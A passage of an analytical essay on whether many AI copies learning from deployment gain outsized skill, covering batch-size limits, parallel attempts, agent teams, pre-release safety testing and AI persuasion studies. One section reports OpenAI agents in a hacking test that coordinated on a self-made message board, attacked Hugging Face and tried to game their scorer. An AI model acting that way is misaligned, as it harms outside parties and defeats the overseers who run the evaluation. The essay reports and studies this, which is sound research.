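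Averaging the copies' weights gives nearly the right result when the changes are small. For example, if two weights should multiply to 1.1, one copy might learn 1.1 and 1 while the other learns 1 and 1.1. Averaging makes each weight 1.05, and their product is 1.1025. It is therefore better to merge often, before the copies drift apart. Cursor avoids the problem by using everyone's feedback to update a single set of weights.

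Giving each user separate weights would also lose most of the savings from batching. LoRA adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, take up much less storage, but Transformer reports that they can't handle large changes in skill. Patel accepts that pooling many separate versions may be harder than updating each one. He says researchers will solve this "in due time" but doesn't explain how.

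### Is continual learning close?

Patel thought in December 2025 that continual learning at a human level could take another 5 to 10 years. People at Anthropic have been more optimistic. According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

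The 2026 papers fit Patel's view better. In March, *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* still assumed that released models gain nothing from use, and proposed a loop to change that. The test with 20 facts followed in July. Patel, writing after Anthropic released its Mythos model in June, still treated continual learning as something yet to come. Cursor's updates are the best working example of learning from use, but they depend on unusually clear feedback. A company could be further ahead than it has said, and Amodei's remark suggests that Anthropic had unpublished results.

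Douglas could also be right in a way that does little for pooled learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Transformer also quotes, thinks that scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. With a long enough context and well-organised notes, an assistant might seem to its user to learn on the job. But the notes would belong to that user, and the assistant's millions of other instances would not learn from them.

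Liu's standard is much stricter. He told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and learn from those experiences without overwriting what it already knew. Google's tests of Hope did not check whether it could learn new skills in real settings.

### Safety tests assume that the model stays fixed

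Most safety testing happens before release, and the results apply to the weights that the testers examined. Patel points out that many proposals for regulating AI rely on testing before release, and that this approach stops working if a model changes every day. Nearly all techniques for making models behave well have the same weakness, because they aim to produce one fixed set of weights. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning.

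A released model gradually accumulates test results, security reviews and approvals from outside bodies. Each refers to one exact set of weights, so changing the weights puts them all in doubt. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats this as the main drawback of learning after release, ahead of the cost of computing.

Companies would also have less time to test models before release. Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. Patel argues that if models learned mainly from use, a company that waited that long would miss four months of experience, and a rival with a worse model could catch up by releasing it sooner.

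He suggests replacing the single test before release with monthly or quarterly inspections. A developer that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor says it can, would release about 144 versions between monthly inspections and more than 400 between quarterly ones. Automatic tests can cover the versions in between, and Cursor runs them before each release. But they find only faults that someone has thought to look for, and OpenAI had no test for the fault that mattered in April 2025.

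Inspectors would also need to test the model on conversations like those it was trained on. Williams and colleagues reached this conclusion after training a model that gave bad advice only to the 2% of users who would reward it. A tester who posed as an ordinary user would have found nothing wrong. Usually only the developer has the training conversations, and the more carefully it protects its users' privacy, the less it can show to anyone else.

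## How much does each additional conversation teach?

By Steinhardt's count, a million people who each talk with a model for an hour give it 114 years of conversation. A person would have those conversations one after another and could use the mistakes in each to do better in the next. The model has them all in the same hour, so it can't use what happens in one to improve the others. A con artist who has deceived 300 people one at a time has therefore had more chances to change his approach than a model that has deceived a million people at once.

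Steinhardt expected little waste in learning from many conversations at once, citing the routine use of batch sizes in the millions and the theory of the critical batch size. That theory also predicts diminishing returns above the critical size, which is less favorable to his argument.

### One learning step

Each round of the averaging that Hinton describes is one learning step. The training program then has to repeat the process with a new batch of examples, because the best direction to move the weights depends on their current values.

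A single conversation is a poor guide to the best direction in which to adjust the model. A customer may have bought the product because the model explained the price well, or because he had already decided to buy it. Researchers call this variation between examples gradient noise.

Suppose the right change to one weight is +0.01, but the changes computed from individual conversations typically miss it by about 1 in either direction. Averaging over B conversations divides this typical error by the square root of B. With 100 conversations the error is 0.1, still ten times the size of the right change. With 10,000 it is 0.01, as large as the right change, and with a million it is 0.001. By then the average points in nearly the right direction, and another nine million conversations would hardly change it. They wouldn't allow a much longer step either, because the direction is right only near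 the current weights.

### The critical batch size

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. (The third author is the Dario Amodei who now runs Anthropic.) For a model that has to reach a given level of skill with B examples in each step,

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit ÷ B)

examples = E_min × (1 + B ÷ B_crit)

S_min is the number of steps a training run would need if each step used unlimited examples. E_min is the number of examples it would need with very small batches and unlimited time. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min ÷ S_min. A run at that batch size needs twice as many steps as S_min and twice as many examples as E_min.

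In a hypothetical case, a model needs at least 1,000 steps to learn some social skill, the critical batch size is one million conversations, and each step requires a day's wait for people's reactions.

| Conversations per step | Steps | Conversations in total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11,000 | 1.1 billion | 30 years |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 2 billion | 5.5 years |
| 10 million | 1,100 | 11 billion | 3.0 years |
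| 100 million | 1,010 | 101 billion | 2.8 years |

Going from one million to ten million conversations per step reduces the number of steps needed by 45%. The next tenfold increase reduces it by 8%. However many users there are, the model needs at least 1,000 steps, which take nearly three years.

The same formula applies to Steinhardt's 114 years. If all million conversations go into one step and the critical batch size is also a million, the model learns as much as it would from 57 years' worth of conversations used with no waste. If the critical batch size is 10,000, the equivalent is a little over one year's worth.

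That compares the model only with itself. Converting its experience into human years also requires it to learn as much from each conversation as a person would. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at this in recent years. He thinks developers have mostly given them better and more varied data.

### What researchers have measured

McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size varied widely between tasks. Averaged over training, it was about 200 images for recognising handwritten digits, 15,000 for recognising the contents of photographs, and 3 million frames for a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. It also grew during training, often by a factor of ten or more, because a model learns the obvious lessons early from a few examples, and the remaining lessons are harder to distinguish from noise.

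These results partly support Steinhardt. Dota is far harder than the old Atari games the researchers also tested, and its noise scale, their estimate of the critical batch size, was roughly a thousand times larger. But training a Dota program did not take vastly more steps, so the researchers suggested that much of the extra computing needed for harder skills could run in parallel.

The batch sizes "in the millions" are less impressive than they sound, however, because developers count tokens or game frames. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size, the largest batch that does no noticeable harm, for two language models learning to predict text. They started short runs with different batch sizes from various points in training. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096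 documents of 4,096 tokens each, so a batch of 17 million tokens contained only a few thousand documents. They also found that the noise scale, which Steinhardt cites, underestimated the useful batch size by several orders of magnitude, so it does not reliably predict the limit.

Learning from conversations would look more like reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The best recent measurement comes from the Chinese company Tencent. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model until it could solve about 77% of the problems from two years of a mathematics competition.

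| Answers per step | Steps | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,400 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 |

Between 1,024 and 8,192 answers per step, using larger batches did not increase the total number of answers the model needed. Above that, it needed 60% more. The step counts are approximate because the researchers tested the model only at intervals. They also had to lengthen the steps as the batches grew. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 without lengthening the steps, the model needed 67% more answers.

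Results from other tasks are similar in size. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of models that detect forbidden content. The main score rose from 0.18 to 0.85 as the batch grew from 128 to 2,048 examples, and was still 0.85 at 4,096.

None of these studies measured the critical batch size for persuasion, but it is probably larger than for maths because the results are noisier. Whether someone gives to charity depends on their mood, their bank balance and who phoned that morning, as well as on what the AI says. Longer tasks are also noisier. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) derived an upper limit on the noise that grows in proportion to the number of actions in an attempt. The critical batch size for a long sales pitch could therefore conceivably be a million conversations, about a hundred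 times what Tencent found for maths.

The Tencent result poses another problem for the sceptics. Its largest batch needed only six steps, so my figure of a thousand would be the wrong one to rely on.

At one step a day, six steps take less than a week. But the six steps improved the model's mathematics, which was already good when the experiment began.

A developer can also take several steps on each day's conversations. In the invented case, splitting ten million conversations into ten batches of a million would cut the time from three years to 200 days, if later steps worked as well as the first. But after the first step, the remaining conversations come from an older version of the model, which can limit the gain. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, tested this on a small maths model. With short steps, taking eight steps per collection of answers instead of one raised the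 model's final accuracy from 19% to 25%. With steps five times as long, one step per collection gave 27%, while one of the two eight-step runs collapsed to 5%.

### When conversations repeat one another

The formula assumes that each batch is a fair sample of everything the model needs to learn. A million conversations from one hour aren't quite a fair sample. If they all take place on the night of a football final, they share a bias that averaging won't remove.

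Even a fair sample contains a lot of repetition. Patel, who doubts that the millionth AI consultant would see much that the others had missed, suggests that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of instances. If every tenfold increase in instances halved the number of mistakes, the system would keep improving, but each added instance would help less. Going from a thousand instances to a million would cut mistakes to an eighth, and the next halving would take nine million more.

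One reader replied to Patel that many jobs have a long tail of rare cases, and that even the billionth copy of an AI researcher would notice important things that the rest had not. Suppose a seller has two answers to a customer's objection, and one succeeds 5% of the time and the other 6%. By a standard rule of thumb, the seller must try each about 8,000 times to tell which works better.

If customers raise the objection in one conversation out of ten, a service with ten million conversations a day can collect those 16,000 trials in about 23 minutes. If they raise it in one out of 100,000, the service needs 160 days. A call centre with a million calls a year would need 1,600 years, so the service could learn a better answer that the call centre never will. But that answer would produce only one extra sale in every ten million conversations.

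Rare cases therefore matter most when together they make up much of the work. A service could study 100,000 rare objections during the same 160 days. If every customer had one of those objections, the service would gain a percentage point with all of them, but it would gain much less if most customers raised the same twenty objections.

A lesson must also be useful elsewhere. Patel describes a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI could learn to do this, but part of what it learned would be about how one laboratory prepares its slides. A million instances in a million workplaces might each learn something new that is of little use to the others.

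### What a lost sale reveals

A salesman who loses a customer can often guess why. A training program may receive only the fact that the sale failed. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), points out that a result of this kind, success or failure, conveys at most one bit of information. It conveys a full bit only if success and failure were equally likely. If p is the chance of success, the average is

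−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

If a pitch works 10% of the time, learning whether it worked conveys 0.47 bits. Jin and colleagues found praise in 1.25% of users' messages, so learning whether a message contains praise conveys about 0.1 bits. At that rate, a million messages provide at most 100,000 bits. Ord estimates that late in training, a model gets about three bits from each token of ordinary text, so it could get as much from a 25,000-word novella.

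Training also applies the single result to everything the model wrote. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, every token in an attempt gets the same share of the credit or blame. If a customer leaves after 40 messages because of one tactless joke, training discourages all 40. Over enough conversations, the credit and blame for the harmless messages cancel out, which is one reason long tasks need large batches.

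Beren Millidge, whose idea of a central "hive mind" Patel passes on, used to find such arguments convincing. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he notes that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps, which should be impossible if the number of bits were what mattered. He argues that most of the bits in ordinary text have nothing to do with the task, whereas a reward is entirely about the task. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) similarly argues that training on examples makes a model absorb useful and irrelevant details alike, while a reward helps to separate them.

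Millidge calls his account speculative and thinks it applies only to a model that already nearly has the skill. A few bits of information, however relevant, can't teach a language from scratch. Chatbots are already fluent and have been trained on an enormous amount of text about selling, flattery and negotiation, so rewards could plausibly improve those skills quickly. Rewards would help much less with discovering a method of persuasion unlike anything in the model's training.

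More detailed feedback would help too. Ord mentions scores for partial success, and a user who writes "you still haven't told me what it costs" gives far more information than one who clicks thumbs-down.

More conversations can't correct a reward for the wrong thing. Wei and colleagues give an approximate formula for how closely a learning step points in the right direction, where 1 is exactly right and 0 is unrelated:

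alignment ≈ c ÷ √(1 + noise scale ÷ B)

Here c is the alignment the step would have with no noise. The formula deals with errors made by a second model that estimates how an attempt is going, but it applies equally well to misleading approval from users. Suppose c is 0.6 because people often approve of replies that don't persuade them, and the noise scale is a million. A million conversations per step give an alignment of 0.42, and ten million give 0.57. No number gives more than 0.6, because additional conversations only help a developer learn more precisely what earns a thumbs-up, which isn't always what persuades people.

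### Lessons that have to come in order

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has discussed a thought experiment in which ten copies of a model that resembles an eight-year-old's brain each spend an hour on a different activity. One reads about trucks, another watches a baking programme, and a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality. Could someone then combine the copies into one model that has learned all ten things as well as if it had done them one after another?

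Byrnes expects a machine-learning engineer to say that the field has always done this, and a biologist to call it science fiction. He himself is cautiously optimistic if the subjects are different enough and the copies merge often, but he thinks some learning has to happen in order. People learn multiplication before exponents, and exponents long before the advanced mathematics that depends on them. Likewise, a thousand copies that can't yet multiply would learn little from a thousand books on exponents.

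A commenter objected that brains are poor evidence either way, because animals can't split and merge and so never had a reason to evolve the ability. He compared parallel learning to watching other people run through a maze full of deadly traps before entering it yourself. Anyone would want to watch as many runs as possible. Byrnes agreed that parallel learning would help, but didn't know how much. It might cut 30 years of learning to 15, or to two.

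The maze also shows why some lessons can only be learned after others. If the first trap kills everybody, even a million runners can teach us only about that trap. Similarly, a chatbot that loses every customer at the greeting gets no practice at closing a sale. People may also change their behaviour in response to what the chatbot learns. Once customers recognise a sales trick, the chatbot needs new conversations to learn what works on them.

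### Where the premise survives

Steinhardt's premise holds up best for skills with quick, clear results, where the model is already competent and people vary a great deal. Examples include writing a message that gets someone to click a link, asking for a small donation, and answering a common objection to a product. Much ordinary fraud also fits this description. The model can try many versions on many kinds of people and find out within minutes which worked.

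The premise does much worse for influence that takes a long time, because of the wait for results that Reed emphasises. If each step needs fresh reactions, the minimum times are:

| Wait for a result | 6 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 week |
| 5 hours | 30 hours | 7 months |
| 1 day | 6 days | 2.7 years |
| 6 months | 3 years | 500 years |

The last row includes a swindler who spends six months winning a victim's trust before asking for money, and anyone trying to change a person's politics permanently. A model could learn the opening moves much sooner, because data on whether someone replies is available within a day.

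## When do many copies achieve more than one?

A model that has to wait months for results will learn slowly however many instances it has. Its owner can still put those instances to work with the skill they already have, and Karnofsky's argument requires only that. The instances can all attempt the same task in the hope that one succeeds, like a hundred people guessing the combination of a safe, or each can take a different part of a larger task, like a hundred people building a ship.

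### Many attempts at one task

Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts don't affect one another. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time looks useless, but 100 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one solution.

That result holds only if every task has the same 2% chance. The average would also be 2% if half the tasks had a 4% chance and the other half had none. A hundred attempts at each task would then solve 98% of the first half and none of the second, or about 49% overall.

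| Attempts at each task | Solved if every task has a 2% chance | Solved if half have 4% and half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

The two cases look almost the same with ten attempts, so a developer who extrapolates from a small test could badly overestimate what a thousand copies would achieve.

Copies of one model are likely to resemble the second case, because they all lack the same knowledge. Voting doesn't remove correlated errors, which are mistakes that copies share because they use the same weights. If 101 copies each answer 60% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all get the same 60% right, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single copy.

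### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much models' answers vary when no single answer is right. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real users, for things like mottos and product descriptions, 50 times each. Another program scored how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers was above 0.8.

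Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. An owner who replaces half the copies with a rival company's model may therefore get less variety than expected.

A similarity score above 0.8 is weaker evidence that two answers express the same idea than it seems. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but neither study collected human answers for comparison.

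Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time and got 750 answers, of which 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, and 23 other comparisons each appeared in fewer than seven answers. The answers about time were among the least varied for the twelve topics they tried.

These results don't measure correlated errors directly, because comparing time to a river isn't an error. They do suggest that repeated attempts help when someone can recognise a better metaphor among the answers. An idea that appears in one answer out of a hundred has a 63% chance of turning up at least once in a hundred attempts, but a vote among the copies would still choose the river every time.

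The owner can also ask for variety. When Jiang and colleagues made the choice of each token more random, 61% of answer pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably made the answers more diverse. A hundred copies with different instructions should therefore search more widely than a hundred with the same instructions, although no instruction can supply a fact that the weights don't contain.

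### Telling which attempt worked

At a 2% success rate, a hundred attempts produce on average two right answers and 98 wrong ones, and someone has to find the two. Suppose a check passes every right answer but also lets through 5% of the wrong ones. About two right answers and five wrong ones pass, so only 29% of the answers that pass are right. With 10,000 attempts, about 200 right answers and 490 wrong ones pass, and the proportion is still 29%. Beyond a certain point, a better check helps more than additional copies.

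When a mathematical proof is written in a formal language, a program can verify every step, so the check is nearly perfect. In programming, tests can run in seconds, but Reed's figures on human maintainers show that they let through much poor work. A suspected software flaw can also be checked quickly by trying to exploit it on a test copy of the program, and an attacker needs only one flaw that works.

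A company's strategy can't be checked this way. The company can enter a market only once, it may wait years for the result, and it never finds out how the other plans would have done. A million copies could each write a plan, but the directors can't read them all, and copies that rank the plans will use the same judgement they used to write them.

In a forecast for 2030, Steinhardt gives three conditions for the tasks that many copies of a model would affect most. The model must be good at the skills involved, compared with people. Any data it needs from the outside world must be quick and easy to collect. The task must also either split in advance into parts that the model can do reliably or have a clear, automatic measure of success.

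Mathematics meets all three conditions. By his count the United States has only about 3,000 mathematicians, so he thought such a model could produce ten times the profession's annual output every few days. Hacking nearly meets the conditions, but it requires some contact with the target. Parts of social science in which researchers spend most of their time finding and labelling sources also come close. He expected smaller gains in machine-learning research, where people would still have to choose the direction and judge the results. Strategy usually fails the second and third conditions, and persuasion meets them only when the result is quick to observe.

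### Dividing the work

Copies that divide a task run into a limit that the computer architect Gene Amdahl described in 1967. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and N copies split the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Suppose one copy finishes a job in 100 hours, and 5 of those hours go to steps that each depend on the one before. The job will take at least 5 hours however many copies share the other 95 hours of work, so adding copies can make it at most 20 times faster.

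| Copies | Hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 20 | 9.75 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.10 | 19.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.00 | 20.0 |

A million copies finish this job only about six minutes sooner than a thousand. Their owner would get much more done by dividing them among a thousand separate jobs, so a huge population of copies suits an economy full of small tasks better than one large project.

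The owner can also raise the limit by making one copy faster. If a copy running 25 times as fast does the sequential part, those 5 hours shrink to 12 minutes and the maximum speed-up rises from 20 to 500. A human organisation can hire more people, but it can't make its best engineer think 25 times faster.

Amdahl's formula leaves out the time workers spend coordinating. If each copy in the example adds 36 seconds of coordination to the job, 100 copies finish in about 7 hours, but 1,000 take about 15. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in teams of AI agents that build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose as teams grew beyond that. Token use only measures cost, though, so a bigger team could still be worth paying for.

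### Small teams with a fixed number of steps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest controlled comparison so far between single agents and teams. It tested teams of at most four agents on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teams were organised in four ways. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the second, a coordinating agent handed out the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents.

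| Task | Success of one agent | Relative change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks with many software tools | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Across all tasks and types of team, the average change was −0.3%.

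Financial analysis gained from using several agents because the work splits easily into separate parts. One agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent would look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object. A team split this work among a researcher, a stock-checker and a builder, although only the builder's job was necessary, and used up its steps sending messages.

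The agents that worked separately did worst overall, with 37% success against 47% for a single agent. Their outputs went into the final answer without comparison or a vote, so this was close to repeated attempts with no check. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks alone. This is only a tendency, because the statistical model behind it explains less than half of the variation, and on the office tasks, where a single agent had 63% success, teams that debated did slightly better.

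These results are better evidence about which types of task suit a team than about what large numbers of copies could do. Kim and colleagues gave a team and a single agent the same total number of steps, so each team member had fewer, whereas Karnofsky's copies would come with additional chips. A team of four is also tiny compared with the number of copies Karnofsky describes, and the newest models in the study date from 2025.

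### Sixty-four copies translate a program

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger case. Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from one programming language to another. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner, who created it, thought a small team would need a year. He finished in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows, each using many copies of Claude to write, review and correct code. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has a conflict of interest.

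Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. About two minutes later, the copies of Claude were undoing one another's work, because they shared a folder and some ran commands that set aside or erased unfinished changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the copies among four folders, with 16 copies in each. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

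Two other copies reviewed every change. They saw the new code without the author's reasoning and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, they found code that looked fine but would have released the same piece of memory twice. Copies with the same weights can therefore catch some of one another's mistakes, at least if they start from different contexts. But these reviewers also missed many mistakes. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translated code still had about 1,600 errors that stopped it from running, and Claude needed another 12 hours to fix them.

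The final check was Bun's existing test suite, which did not depend on Claude's judgement. The suite had a million individual checks and was written in a language that the translation didn't affect. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the new version since June and that barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number newer than any official release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim.

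This is about as favourable a case as an owner could hope for, because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do, most files could be translated separately, and a million tests were ready. Few jobs in an ordinary company come with so many tests. Even in this case, translation took only about two of the 11 days, so more copies at that stage would have saved two days at most. Sumner also spent most of the period reading outputs and correcting the workflows.

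### Agents that organised themselves

Sumner told his copies how to work together, but in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents began to cooperate even though the company had meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

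OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and some of them improvised a message board in a shared software system. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of those involved were instances of one unreleased model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

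The test gave the agents a common problem. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the permitted method, so many agents could not have succeeded honestly, however many times they tried. The agents wanted to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

Karnofsky's scenario assumes that copies would cooperate, and the incident makes that easier to believe. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that the others could use the results. A lone agent can't learn from an experiment that ends its own run, so this gave the group an advantage over any single member. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability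 probably couldn't have reached, even given a very long time.

The copies also understood one another's terse messages, which seem to contain far too little context. METR suggests this may be because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This is evidence that copies can follow each other's work. Two agents also came up with the same idea, a personal mailbox, about five hours apart and apparently independently.

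But the same similarity may have helped a mistake spread. Within hours, the agents had a general way to produce the answers that the test asked for. They thought the scorer would also review how they had got the answers, so they didn't rely on this method, and hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the review. METR's understanding is that OpenAI's scorer did no such review, so the agents could have just submitted the answers. The belief came from a published paper about the test and circulated on the board, so the weights weren't its only source, but a thousand copies failed to correct it.

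The group was not especially efficient either. Agents duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and accidentally posted under each other's names. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. By the end of the period METR examined, the agents hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. METR can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

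Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. But these agents were already using the board, and the tens of thousands that never did might have behaved differently. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain much of their readiness to help, though METR did not investigate this.

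The agents also did not need a shared plan for the world, which the members of Bostrom's copy clan would need. They were all trying to pass a test, and none would have gained from another's failure. The incident therefore does not show what copies would do if one worked for a buyer and another for the seller.

The account has weaknesses. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and the company set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. They had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of it. METR warns that this may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

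Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why. Activity fell sharply, and the next day Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. Karnofsky's copies would first have to find somewhere safe from such interruptions, but these agents were still running on OpenAI's machines. Their messages remained after they stopped, and a later group of agents found the board and adopted a method of signing messages that the first group had devised. Some of the first group's work therefore reached new instances without any change to the weights.

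## Persuasion: what the experiments show

Instances that try to persuade people don't have to coordinate, because each can talk with its own listener. This avoids most of the trouble that OpenAI's agents had on their message board. What an operator can achieve depends on how persuasive one instance is, whether practice would make it more persuasive, and how many people will talk to the AI. Researchers have measured how persuasive a single instance is fairly well, and in text it already beats very good human persuaders.

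### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The most thorough comparison is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting the data.

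In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner, and then rated it again. Each participant got a randomly chosen partner and wasn't told whether it was a person or an AI. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, with six messages from each side. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, and the researchers counted only the shift in agreement beyond that group's. The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue by supplying information.

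The human persuaders ranged from laypeople to world champion debaters. The researchers recruited 132 laypeople from an online survey service. They also held a four-round tournament for 1,154 other people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and received £140 an hour.

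| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted opinion by about 13 points. Its lead over coached debaters is based on a single experiment, while the other leads use AI's average across three experiments. Within one experiment, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching, so coaching seems to have closed about a third of the gap.

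No individual did better than AI either. In the first two experiments, AI averaged 13.9 points, and the highest of 318 estimates for individual people was 9.9. The statistical method pulls such estimates towards the group average, but a version without that adjustment found no more high scorers than chance would produce. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

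The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion could get people to give money, not just change a rating. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for this charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude increased donations by 21.3p per person, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6p. The ratio is rough because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be between 1.5p and 11.6p. Claude's lead was 14.7p, up from 10.8p in an earlier version of the paper that Clark reported in *Import AI 462*.

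A gift of a few pence is too small a sacrifice to test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, but the result shows that AI's lead extends beyond questionnaires.

### Where the lead comes from

Human debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply averaging 54 words, while AI answered in under a second with replies averaging 294 words.

To test whether this difference explained the result, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and kept its messages to an average of 55 words. With these limits, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. In the same experiment, AI without the limits was 4.2 points more persuasive than the limited version.

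The extra words seem to have mattered because they contained more claims. AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI.

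Participants' impressions support the same conclusion. Those who talked with the slowed AI gave ratings about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for how well it had understood them and how much they had enjoyed the conversation were only about 6 points lower.

Thirteen groups is a small number, though, and the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of speed because it changed both at once. The number of claims could also matter for several reasons. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may assume that a case with many arguments is strong.

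Whether the claims were true made surprisingly little difference to participants' impressions. Participants whose partners made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

AI's advantage in these experiments therefore came from how quickly it could produce text within one conversation, so a single instance running alone would have done just as well.

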